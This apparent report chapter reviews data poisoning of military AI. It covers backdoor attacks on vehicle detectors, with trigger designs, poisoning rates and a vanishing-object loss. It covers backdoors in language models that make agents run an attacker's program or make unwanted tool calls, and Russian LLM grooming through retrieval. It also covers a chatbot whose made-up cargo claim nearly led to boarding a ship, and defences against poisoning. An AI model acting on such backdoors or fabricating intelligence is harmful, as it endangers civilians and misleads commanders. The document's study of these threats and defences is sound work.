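An army can also influence an enemy's data without access to the enemy's computers. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja et al., 2025), a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, suggests putting physical patches on buildings or vehicles that the enemy is likely to record. The enemy will then label the resulting images itself, presumably correctly, so this method mainly allows correct-label attacks.

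Hershkovitz calls poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability". That is fair for public information sources, but the memorandum's four main cases concern a Microsoft chatbot, web-scale datasets, a Russian-linked propaganda network and a study of drug dosing. None involves target recognition, where the public evidence comes from experiments.

### The TNO experiment

Liezenga and colleagues provide the most direct measurement of poisoning in a military vehicle detector. They built a dataset, MilCivVeh, from online pictures. It has 1,456 images with 2,438 marked objects in three classes: civilian cars, military trucks and military tanks.

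A backdoor attack adapted from BadDet (2022) blended a colourful square patch into the top left corner of some training images and relabelled every object in those images as "military truck". The aim was to make the detector label every object a military truck whenever the patch appeared.

The team fine-tuned two pretrained detectors, YOLOv3 and the newer YOLOv10, on the poisoned data. They tried nine patch sizes, from 10 to 50 pixels wide, in images resized to 320 by 320 pixels. They tested each detector on clean images and on images that all contained the patch. For clean images, they reported the F1 score, which is high only if precision and the detection rate are both high. The ranges below cover the nine patch sizes.

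| Detector | Training images poisoned | F1 on clean images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | None | 94.2% | – |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 77.4–86.0% | 17.3–28.9% |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 62.0–75.1% | 35.0–52.2% |
| YOLOv10 | None | 94.9% | – |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 87.9–92.2% | 5.2–10.0% |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 79.9–86.1% | 17.3–39.4% |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 64.6–76.7% | 37.1–49.5% |

The attack succeeded most often, 52.2% of the time, with 40% of the images poisoned and the largest patch. In that run, YOLOv3's F1 score on clean images was 71.5%, nearly 23 points lower than without poisoning. Anyone who tested the detector on correctly labelled images would have noticed the drop. With 20% poisoned, tested only on YOLOv10, the detector lost less accuracy, but the attack never succeeded more than 10% of the time.

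Even the 52.2% may be weak evidence that the patch works. The poisoned detectors also misclassified many vehicles as military trucks in clean images, often at a similar or higher rate than in images with the patch. If a detector makes this mistake for 45% of vehicles with the patch and 45% without it, the patch has had no effect. An attack success rate therefore needs to be compared with the rate of the same error in clean images.

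The false labels alone could produce this pattern. If 40% of the images are poisoned and the network ignores the patch, a typical tank has the label "tank" about 60% of the time and "military truck" about 40% of the time. The network's best guess is still "tank", but by a small enough margin that an awkward angle can change it to "military truck". At 20% poisoning the split is 80 to 20, so the margin is much larger. This would explain why attack success rose steeply with the share of poisoned images but showed no clear relation to patch size.

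The original BadDet attack did better against YOLOv3 on everyday photographs. With 30% of the images poisoned, it succeeded 48.5% of the time on one public dataset and 75.7% on another. MilCivVeh's small size may partly explain the difference, since poisoning 30% of it gives the model fewer than 440 images from which to learn the patch.

Liezenga and colleagues acknowledge that most of their images show large vehicles from ground level and that they inserted the patches digitally, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a detector of small vehicles in overhead images would respond. It does show that this simple method, on a small military dataset, causes visible damage before it gives the attacker reliable control.

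### Finding the patches with AutoDetect

The TNO team also built AutoDetect, a method for finding patched images before training. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The autoencoder learned from ordinary photographs, so it rebuilds ordinary scenes fairly well and strange patterns badly.

AutoDetect measures the rebuilding error at each pixel and averages it over every 25-by-25-pixel square in the image. It uses a set of clean images to establish which errors are normal, and 99 images were enough for MilCivVeh. It then flags a new image if the highest average error in any square is above a chosen level. The recommended level is one that at least 95% of squares in clean images would fall below. Averaging over small squares matters because a patch covers less than 1% of the image and would barely change the error for the whole image.

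On MilCivVeh, AutoDetect scored 0.941, and the best rival tested there, a patch-finding method called PAD, scored 0.902. The score is the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen poisoned image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AutoDetect's lead over PAD was much larger on MS COCO, a standard public dataset of everyday photographs, where AutoDetect scored 0.965 and PAD scored 0.633.

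Most of AutoDetect's warnings could be wrong in real use, even with a score of 0.941. Half the images in the test were poisoned, and a real dataset would probably contain far fewer. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images are poisoned, and the chosen level catches 85% of them while flagging 10% of the clean ones. Someone then has to check 85 poisoned images and 990 clean ones. That is still much less work than checking all 10,000, but 15 poisoned images stay in the training data.

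AutoDetect's main weakness is small patches. On MS COCO, its usual setting scored 0.503 for patches 10 pixels wide and 0.527 for patches 15 pixels wide, which is close to guessing. Liezenga and colleagues doubt that patches this small can poison a detector well enough to matter, but their highest success rate at 30% poisoning, 39.4%, came with a 10-pixel patch. The false labels may have caused that result too, but in that case the mislabeled images are the threat, and AutoDetect doesn't use labels. The team also hasn't yet tested whether removing the flagged images and retraining produces a sound detector.

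### Do stealthier attacks change the picture?

Liezenga and colleagues warn that the danger would be much greater if the correct-label attacks that already work on simpler image classifiers were adapted to object detectors. Cheng, Hu and Cheng had already described one such attack in *Attacking by Aligning* (2023). Because a detector also learns what empty background looks like, the attacker scatters a trigger over the background of some training images and leaves the labels unchanged. The detector learns to treat the trigger as background, so it tends to miss objects that carry it. With 5% of the images poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 92% of the time.

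This attack would suit an army that can place objects but can't change labels. It could lay painted panels on fields and roofs for years, wait for the enemy to photograph them, and then fix the same panels to its tanks. But the panels would have to appear in a fair share of the enemy's training images. A later test also casts doubt on the 92% figure. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) scaled the trigger to match the object, as it would be in a real scene, and success fell to 32–38% on three detectors. Varying the trigger's size during training raised it to 55–80%, but the detector that reached 80% also lost about 12 points of ordinary accuracy (mean average precision).

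*CIS-BA* (Zhao, Lang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that requires changes only to labels, which a labelling contractor could make. The trigger was an arrangement of ordinary objects, in this case a person under an umbrella. The researchers found this arrangement in 1,779 of the 118,287 training images in MS COCO, about 1.5%, and changed or deleted labels in those images. They then filmed people with umbrellas in different light, from different angles and from as far as 17 metres away. The attack succeeded more than 97% of the time. AutoDetect would not help against this attack, because the training images themselves are unaltered.

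A military version might teach a detector to ignore any tank parked beside a certain kind of trailer. However, the attacker can't add pictures, so the arrangement must already be common in the data. Zhao and colleagues found that the attack works only if more than about 0.9% of the images are poisoned. The absolute number of poisoned images probably matters too. In a dataset the size of MilCivVeh, 1.5% is 22 images, which may be too few for a detector to learn the association.

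Dunnett and colleagues conclude that poisoned data alone are an unreliable way to put a backdoor in an object detector. They tested small stamped squares and did not try arrangements of objects, which may explain why their conclusion seems to conflict with the umbrella result. They also found that earlier success rates could mislead. On MS COCO, the original BadDet attack made detectors give the attacker's label to about 99% of the objects with a trigger. But the detectors also kept the correct label for 45–76% of these objects, so an analyst would see both labels on them.

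An attacker who controls training as well as data can do much better. Dunnett and colleagues add a second penalty whenever the detector recognises an object that carries the trigger. If $z$ is the score for the object's true class and $\tau$ is a level the attacker chooses, the penalty is

$$-\log\!\left(1-\frac{1}{1+e^{-(z-\tau)}}\right) = \log\!\left(1+e^{\,z-\tau}\right).$$

It is almost zero when $z$ is well below $\tau$ and about 5 when $z$ is 5 points above $\tau$. Training therefore lowers the true class's score, but only for objects with the trigger. On MS COCO, 97–98% of these objects disappeared from the detectors' output.

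The attack's success rate fell from 93–98% in digital images to 60–85% with physical triggers on real traffic signs, which is still high enough to concern an army. Further training on 50 or 100 clean images, about 2% and 4% of the clean training data, often failed to remove the backdoor, and in most cases the attack still worked more than 40% of the time. A developer who fine-tunes a downloaded detector on a small set of tank pictures therefore can't count on that to remove a backdoor. The experiment differs from that situation, though, because its clean images came from the same traffic-sign dataset rather than from a new task.

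In *DETOUR* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), the attacker supplies a pretrained detector, and the trigger is a mug. *DETOUR* also tested an older attack that always put a patch in the same place during training. That attack worked 85% of the time when the patch was in that place, but only about 4% of the time on average across the whole image. Liu and colleagues therefore trained with pictures of the mug from many angles and in many sizes and positions. They poisoned 30% of the training data for attacks that change an object's class and 70% for attacks that make it disappear.

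Such shares would be easy to spot in a public dataset, but a malicious supplier can use them because the customer receives only the finished model. The TNO result is therefore reassuring about crude tampering with a dataset that the defender can inspect and test, but not about downloaded models. None of these newer attacks was tested on military vehicles, so it is still unknown how well they would work against a tank detector.

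### The legal debate on covert poisoning

Armed forces also have to decide whether to poison an enemy's data themselves, possibly years before a war. *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), a post on Articles of War, a law blog of West Point's Lieber Institute, argues that the United States should. Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, proposes using Title 50 of the US Code, which governs covert action and requires a formal presidential finding and notification of Congress. In his view, US intelligence agencies could then lawfully corrupt the data behind a rival's reconnaissance and targeting systems in peacetime.

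Conti thinks a compromised engineer on the other side would give the best chance of success, though this is also the hardest and riskiest method. The aim is partly psychological, because an enemy that distrusts its targeting software may go back to slower human decisions even if little of its data is corrupt.

Conti accepts that the law of armed conflict doesn't strictly bind such operations in peacetime, but wants planners to follow its principles as policy. That would mean targeting military systems and designing triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations. Conti also concedes that rivals could retaliate, and that the United States is particularly exposed because it uses open, commercial and foreign datasets. If a corrupted system killed civilians, its owner could blame the United States.

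In Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026), Samuel White of the National University of Singapore is more worried about where the poisoned data will end up. Civilian and military organisations share and reuse datasets, so corruption meant for a targeting system can spread to hospitals or aid agencies. The corruption can also be very hard to remove once models have learned from it. White contrasts this with contaminating the fuel of an armoured vehicle, which has limited consequences for civilians.

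White also identifies a legal gap for poisoning carried out in peacetime. During an armed conflict, a poisoning operation may legally count as an attack if its planners can reasonably expect it to cause injury or damage. The same operation in peacetime mostly escapes the law of armed conflict, even if the harm comes during a later war. Human rights law fills only part of this gap.

To fill the remaining gaps, White turns to the Martens Clause, an 1899 provision under which principles of humanity still protect people in cases that treaties don't cover. Planners would ask whether they could foresee harm to civilians, how essential the affected systems are, and whether the damage is reversible. White admits that lawyers usually confine the clause to armed conflict and that it gives no precise rules.

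The two posts address different questions. Conti's is mainly about what US law allows the government to do, and a presidential finding doesn't settle whether the operation is wise or lawful under international law. Much also depends on how the data is poisoned, because an insider who alters one army's private dataset can keep the effects fairly contained, while poisoned images in a public dataset reach everyone who downloads them.

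The TNO experiment shows another problem with Conti's proposal, even if the data never spread. The attack was meant to work only when the patch was present, but the detectors also misclassified vehicles as military trucks in images without the patch. One of the three classes was civilian cars. An army that poisoned an enemy's targeting system this way could make that enemy more likely to fire on civilians, including in places where no one had used a trigger.

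## Poisoned text and outdated records in decision-support systems

An attacker needs access to a set of labelled images to corrupt a tank detector, but anyone can publish text on the public web, where language models get most of their training data. Many systems also search the web each time they answer a question. A decision-support system built on a language model may therefore take in text written by people working for an enemy. It also depends on official records, which can mislead it if they are out of date, even when nobody has tampered with them.

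### Three entry points for bad text

A language model predicts the next token, meaning a word or part of a word, from the text before it. Developers first pretrain it on a huge collection of text, then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples so that it answers questions, follows instructions and refuses some requests. Both stages set the model's parameters. When someone later asks a question, many systems also search the web or a private archive and add the most relevant documents to the model's input, a step called retrieval.

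In symbols, the system draws its answer $a$ from the distribution

$$p_\theta(a \mid q, r_1, \dots, r_k),$$

where $\theta$ is the parameters, $q$ is the question and $r_1$ to $r_k$ are the retrieved documents. Poisoned text in pretraining or fine-tuning changes $\theta$, so it can affect everyone who uses the model until the developers retrain it. A planted document changes only one of the $r$ terms. It matters only for questions where the search finds it, and an administrator can delete it or block the site it came from.

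Retrieval partly solves a distribution shift problem. A model's parameters contain nothing about events after its training data end, so without retrieval a system can't report which bridge the enemy destroyed last week. But people have had the least time to check the newest reports, and in a war many of those reports come from one of the warring sides.

### The 250-document study

The best-known measurement of pretraining poisoning is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained a piece of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then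 random tokens. The aim was to create a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after the trigger.

The team measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is high for text that is hard to predict. For a text of $n$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$ it is

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right).$$

Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. Perplexity is 10 if every token has a probability of one in ten. No attack succeeded with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size.

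The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the same 250 documents were enough to poison both. Those documents made up about 420,000 of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

The explanation is probably similar to that of the white cross in the previous section. Ordinary documents never contain the trigger, so adding more of them does little to undo the link between the trigger and gibberish. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models learn from fewer examples. However, in a separate test, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

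People often overstate this result. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*, a Czech article on Russian propaganda, presents it as showing that 250 documents will get a piece of information into a model of any size. But the largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters, compared with 405 billion in the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The pretraining experiments tested only backdoors that produce gibberish or switch the output to German, and Souly and colleagues did not check whether either would survive realistic fine-tuning. Unlike a secret trigger, a false claim about a well-known event is contradicted by thousands of other documents, so the share of poisoned text probably matters a good deal for such claims.

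An enemy who got the trigger into a document could make the system produce gibberish, leaving it useless for that document, but headquarters staff would see at once that something was wrong. A fluent but false answer, or an action nobody asked for, would be more dangerous.

### Harmful commands instead of gibberish

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether poisoned pretraining data could make an agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. An agent is a system whose output a computer carries out as commands. They trained three small models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then turned the models into agents using only clean data.

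They tried two triggers. One was a rare string of symbols, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which can appear in a user's own request without the attacker's help. The table shows the share of prompts on which the finished agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries.

| Model size | File path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
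|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Counting any success in 32 tries makes the attack look more reliable than it is. An agent that issued the command in 8% of single tries would do so at least once in 32 tries about 93% of the time, since $1-0.92^{32} \approx 0.93$. Hu and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that an attacker has many chances and needs only one success. That is reasonable for someone who wants a foothold in a network, but an enemy who needs a system to fail at a particular moment would care more about the single-try rate.

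Without the trigger, the poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and they did about as well as unpoisoned models on ordinary tasks, so ordinary tests would miss this backdoor too. The attack's success rate rose with model size, which is worrying because armed forces use much larger models than these.

However, the 0.1% used in this attack amounts to roughly 500,000 documents, far more than 250. When Hu and colleagues used 2,500 documents and the rare string, the largest model issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20% in a matching run with the full amount. They trained only one model with the smaller amount, so the 1.4% is uncertain. Still, it suggests that making a model take a specific harmful action requires many more documents than making it produce gibberish, at least if the behavior has to survive fine-tuning.

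### Poisoned fine-tuning examples

An attacker who can alter the fine-tuning data needs fewer poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

*SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, testing a backdoor that makes the model issue an unwanted tool call (an instruction to other software) in response to a trigger. A run counted as a success if the attack worked at least 90% of the time. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. So a developer can't neutralise the poisoned examples by adding more clean ones.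 The attacker needs clean examples too, because with too few of them the model makes the call without the trigger, and the backdoor is easy to catch.

Armed forces have some advantage during fine-tuning because they can choose who writes the examples and can read a sample of them. If 1,000 of 5,000 examples are poisoned and look wrong to a careful reader, someone who checks 20 at random has only about a 1% chance of finding none of the poisoned ones ($0.8^{20} \approx 0.01$). The check fails if the poisoned examples look normal, or if they buy a model that somebody else has already fine-tuned.

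### Retrieved documents and the Pravda network

Attacks on retrieval systems need the least poisoned data. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) describes one such attack, PoisonedRAG, which succeeded more than 90% of the time by adding five malicious documents for each targeted question. The attacker has to guess the question and get the documents into the collection that the system searches. Inserting them is hard in a closed military archive but fairly easy on the open web, which intelligence analysts also use.

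The most discussed real attempt is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that spread pro-Russian material in many languages. It has no connection with the newspaper Pravda. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a language model for European languages, reports that the French government agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024 and that the network published over 3.6 million articles that year. The sites only republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

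Few people seem to read these sites, so the American Sunlight Project, a research group, suspected that the intended audience is software. It named the tactic "LLM grooming", as its researchers explain in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*. The group inferred the motive from how the network behaves.

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a much lower rate in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. They put 13 questions to four chatbots several times, from Manchester and Bern, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% repeated a false claim. 8% cited a Pravda site, but most of those answers didn't support the claim.

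The citations came almost entirely from narrow questions about details that only Pravda sites had covered. Alyukov and colleagues call such gaps in coverage "data voids" and conclude that they, rather than deliberate manipulation, explain most of what the researchers saw. They also criticise NewsGuard for withholding its full question set and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation.

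The criticism of the 33% figure is convincing, but the two explanations overlap. A propagandist can find a gap in news coverage and fill it, or create one by inventing an event that no honest outlet would cover. Thirteen questions are also too few to estimate how often this works.

The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large with questions on topics with little reliable coverage. Both models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 answers. Many of these answers included a warning or named the source. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48% of the answers that repeated it and Claude in 28%, or about 34% and 20% of all answers.

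One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Across eight attempts, Mistral's answers ranged from an unqualified yes, citing the Russian defence ministry, to a statement that there was no evidence of a capture. Claude attributed the claim to the ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. A military planner might ask who holds a village, and during an offensive there may be no reliable public report for days.

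The Pravda network may be a small part of the problem. Defence24's *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence* summarises a November 2026 study by the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, which examined 31,739 chatbot answers about elections in Latvia and Sweden. Of 4,531 citations to sources the study classed as hostile, 44 led to Pravda sites. Far more led to older outlets such as Sputnik and the Russian foreign ministry. For Latvia, 34.6% of answers in Russian cited at least one hostile source, compared with 4% of answers in Latvian. An analyst who has good reason to search in the enemy's language will therefore see more enemy material.

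Blocking known sites removes citations to them more reliably than it removes their claims. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers drawing on search results from those sites fell from 30 of 34 to 1. The number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly changed (10 in one condition and 13 in the other), although the sample was too small to be conclusive. *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) gives a likely reason. Trained readers annotated 2,183 search results in nine languages, and a blocklist missed most of the documents that supported Russian propaganda because mainstream sites also carried such material.

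### Has the propaganda reached the training data?

When a chatbot cites a Pravda page, it has usually found the page through a search, so the citation alone doesn't show that the model was trained on it. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, searched for articles from the Pravda network in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later, which is still very few compared with the roughly 2 billion pages in each monthly release.

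DFRLab couldn't test whether a model had learned these articles, because the training data for the model it used, Llama 3.1 405B, end in December 2023. It tested older material instead. When given the opening of an article by the Russian outlet RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model completed the text almost word for word. Common Crawl had stored that article at least 17 times. But the model reproduced nothing from another Russian operation, even though Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. The fact that a text is in Common Crawl therefore doesn't show that a model has learned it. The evidence doesn't fully support DFRLab's prediction that the Pravda material will "almost certainly" skew future models.

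One obstacle is that developers filter the archive before training. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much planted text would get through if an attacker posted it as comments on other people's websites. They simulated this on archived pages so as not to disturb real sites. About 3.4% of pages had comments, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived filtering. The chance for a page taken at random is then

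$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013,$$

or about 1 in 750. At that rate an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the training data, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. The Pravda network owns its pages and can skip the first step, but a developer who recognises its domains can remove them all, as the makers of TildeOpen did.

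Planted text that gets into the training data may still have little influence. Graf and colleagues also trained models on planted text that favoured one company over a rival, using pairs such as Boeing and Airbus. The models shifted towards the favoured company. After fine-tuning on clean data, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the shift, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%.

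Hu and colleagues found the opposite, that larger models were more likely to keep the backdoor. The results may differ because fine-tuning changes how a model answers ordinary questions, where a preference between companies would appear. The fine-tuning data never contain the attacker's trigger, so they don't correct the model's response to it. If so, broad propaganda should fade more in training than a narrow backdoor does. As of December 2026, there is good evidence that Russian sites influence chatbots through retrieval, but the Pravda network has not been shown to affect any model's parameters.

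### The Minab strike

Two of the most serious reported failures of 2026 are not known to involve poisoning. On 28 February, the first day of the war with Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the city of Minab, killing more than 150 people, around 120 of them children.

The school's site had once belonged to an Iranian military compound. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that by 2017 satellite images showed walls between the school and the compound, and separate entrances. Images from 2018 showed painted walls and a football pitch. In 2019 a US analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database for preparing strikes. Staff reviewed the building again in later years but did not update the main database. The planners seem never to have received the warning, though people have described it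 as ignored.

This resembles concept shift, because the database entry stayed the same while the correct answer changed from "military" to "school". Recent images or the 2019 note could have exposed the error.

Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* relays a September 2026 Bloomberg report in which anonymous officials described an internal Pentagon review. The officials blamed outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work to reduce civilian harm, and too much reliance on AI. Some personnel at US Central Command expected Maven to detect old or inconsistent intelligence. With Maven's help, work on target lists took minutes instead of hours, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Nobody from the civilian-harm teams reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

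Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* quotes Palantir's reply that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Palantir also said there is no evidence its software was at fault. According to a person familiar with the matter, the company has since added tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies.

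Palantir's reply and the officials' account can both be true. Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposed targets rest on outdated records, and analysts who check each target carefully catch 8, leaving 2. If the analysts believe the software checks the age of records, they may look less carefully and catch only 2, leaving 8. Software that was never built to make that check will miss all 8, even though it works as designed. The errors then get through because each part of the organisation assumes that another part has dealt with them.

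The Pentagon has not publicly confirmed any of this. Its investigation began in March, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, and Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reported that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Until it does, the public can't judge how much Maven, the staff cuts and the pace of the campaign were each to blame. The old record would also have been dangerous in a slower campaign without AI, but analysts would have had more time to compare it with recent images.

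### The Chinese cargo ship

In Minab a correct observation failed to reach the people who needed it. CNN reported in September 2026 that, in another incident during the same war, US forces had prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because a false intelligence report said it carried parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that an analyst at a special operations command in Hawaii used a chatbot to examine information about the ship's cargo manifest, and that the chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo.

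The analyst then used AI again, to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report. Officers who received it treated it like any other report. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and military aircraft were in the air when officials looked at the report more closely, found that AI had helped produce it, and called off the operation.

The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first, because the standard format made the chatbot's claim look like the work of trained people following the usual procedure. If the claim had stayed a chatbot's answer on an analyst's screen, it would have looked provisional, and a colleague might have asked where it came from. Each later recipient was further from the original manifest and had less reason to question the claim. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that, according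 to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before and the services had no common guidelines for catching them.

The error could still be corrected because somebody rechecked the evidence before the boarding. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* notes that it isn't clear what prompted them, or what checks the report had passed earlier. CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. Press accounts call the mistake a hallucination, meaning that the model made up the information. But so little is public that outsiders can't rule out that the model misread a genuine manifest or relied on a false document.

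## Finding tampered data and telling attack from malfunction

To tell whether an error like the one about the Chinese ship was accidental or resulted from a forgery, investigators need to know which data went into the system and whether anyone had changed them. Defences against tampering therefore begin when someone records an image or text, and continue through training to the finished model.

### Records of where data came from

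A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing one pixel of an image gives a completely different hash, and constructing a second file with the same hash is impractical. A developer who stores the hash of every image when it arrives can recompute the hashes before training and find any file that has changed. A digital signature also shows who approved the file.

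*AI Data Security* (2025) recommends both. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote this guidance with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance also advises organisations to record where data came from and who has handled it, and to keep these provenance records in a signed ledger that people can add to but not alter. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, developers should abort the run and audit the whole database.

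Hashes work well against the expired-domain trick described earlier. If a dataset's makers publish a hash beside each link, developers can discard every image that no longer matches. According to NSA, buying enough domains to poison a large public dataset often costs about $1,000, and it cost as little as $60 for COYO-700M.

Hashes don't help when someone adds false text to Wikipedia just before one of its twice-monthly snapshots, because the snapshot itself then contains that text. The NSA cites an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. Wikipedia could make this harder by copying its pages in random order, or by freezing edits until reviewers have checked them.

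Pages collected straight from the web have no trusted original to compare with. NSA suggests that developers could accept a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. That would stop an attacker with one site, but the Pravda network has many and could easily pass the test. The guidance's safer advice is that organisations should not use web-crawled data for now if they cannot check it.

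A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed since the hash was recorded, but not that the file was reliable then. Hershkovitz makes the same point about signatures and ledgers, which assume trustworthy sources. If an army painted misleading patterns on its roofs, for example, drone pictures of them would enter the enemy's database with valid signatures. The record of the Minab school would also have passed a hash check, because the problem was that nobody had updated it.

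### Screening before training

Screening examines the content of the data. One method compares each image with the images most similar to it, say the top ten. If nine of those are labelled "tank" and the image itself is labelled "truck", a person should look at it. Other methods sort images into clusters and flag those that fit none. Still others, such as AutoDetect, learn what normal data look like and flag departures. Hershkovitz describes such checks as fast, cheap and effective against crude attacks like swapped labels.

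Filters that remove suspicious examples fail when the poisoned ones look normal. Correct-label poisoning leaves no wrong label to find, and attackers can also make their examples resemble a small but genuine group. This is a problem for armed forces because rare examples may be the ones they need most. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 images includes five of a new enemy tank and 20 poisoned images that look ordinary. A filter that removes the 50 most unusual images could delete all five images of the tank and keep all 20 poisoned ones.

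NSA also suggests adding enough clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned data, so that the model forgets it. But the 250-document study later found that much more clean text did not prevent backdoors. Extra clean data should still help against ordinary false labels, because the clean examples contradict them.

### Letting many models vote

Voting can guarantee that a limited number of poisoned examples won't change an answer, which screening can't do. The developer divides the training data into 100 separate parts, trains one model on each part and uses the majority's answer. Suppose 70 models label a tile "tank" and 30 label it "no tank". A poisoned example is in only one part, so at worst it changes one model's vote. Each changed vote narrows the gap of 40 by two, so an attacker needs at least 20 poisoned examples to force a tie.

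In general, if $a$ models vote for the winning answer and $b$ for the runner-up, $m$ poisoned examples cannot change the result as long as

$$m < \frac{a-b}{2}.$$

The proof holds whatever the poison looks like, so it also covers the correct-label attacks that screening misses. Hershkovitz warns that some poisoned examples can fool several models at once. This is a weakness when the models share training data, but an example can't influence a model that wasn't trained on it.

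The guarantee depends on how the developers split the images. If they shuffle the images and cut them into 100 parts, one extra image could push many others into different parts and change many models. They can avoid this by using each image's hash to choose its part. Altering an image may still move it to another part and affect two models, so an altered image counts as two poisoned examples. Training must also be repeatable, so that the same data always produce the same model.

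The method fails if the starting model is poisoned. If developers fine-tune all 100 models from one downloaded detector with a backdoor, all 100 may respond to the trigger, making the vote unanimous but wrong. This is a serious gap for most of the Ukrainian developers Vasankari met, because they start from pretrained detectors.

The method reduces accuracy because each model learns from only 1% of the data. Splitting the Finnish Navy's 1,299 sonar images into 100 parts would leave 13 per model, or about three of each class. Voting cancels some of the models' random errors, but not the errors they share because none has seen enough mines. Splitting the images into ten parts would leave 130 per model, but then even a unanimous vote would be safe against only four poisoned examples.

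Close votes reduce the guarantee further. Suppose the majority is right about 85 of 100 tank tiles, but wins by more than 38 votes on only 50 of those 85. The detection rate is 85% without an attack, but the developers can guarantee only 50% against 19 poisoned examples. A drone would also have to run 100 models on every tile. Voting therefore suits large datasets and well-equipped headquarters better than small military collections and cheap aircraft.

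### Scanning a finished model for backdoors

A buyer often receives a model without its training data, and can only examine the model itself. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to develop ways of doing this. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main methods.

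Weight analysis checks a model's parameters for statistical anomalies, usually by comparing them with those of models known to be clean or backdoored. It is fast, but it works best on small models because a backdoor's effect on the parameters of a large model can be too slight to stand out. It is easier if the inspector has the clean model from which the suspect model was fine-tuned, because the differences between the two may reveal the backdoor.

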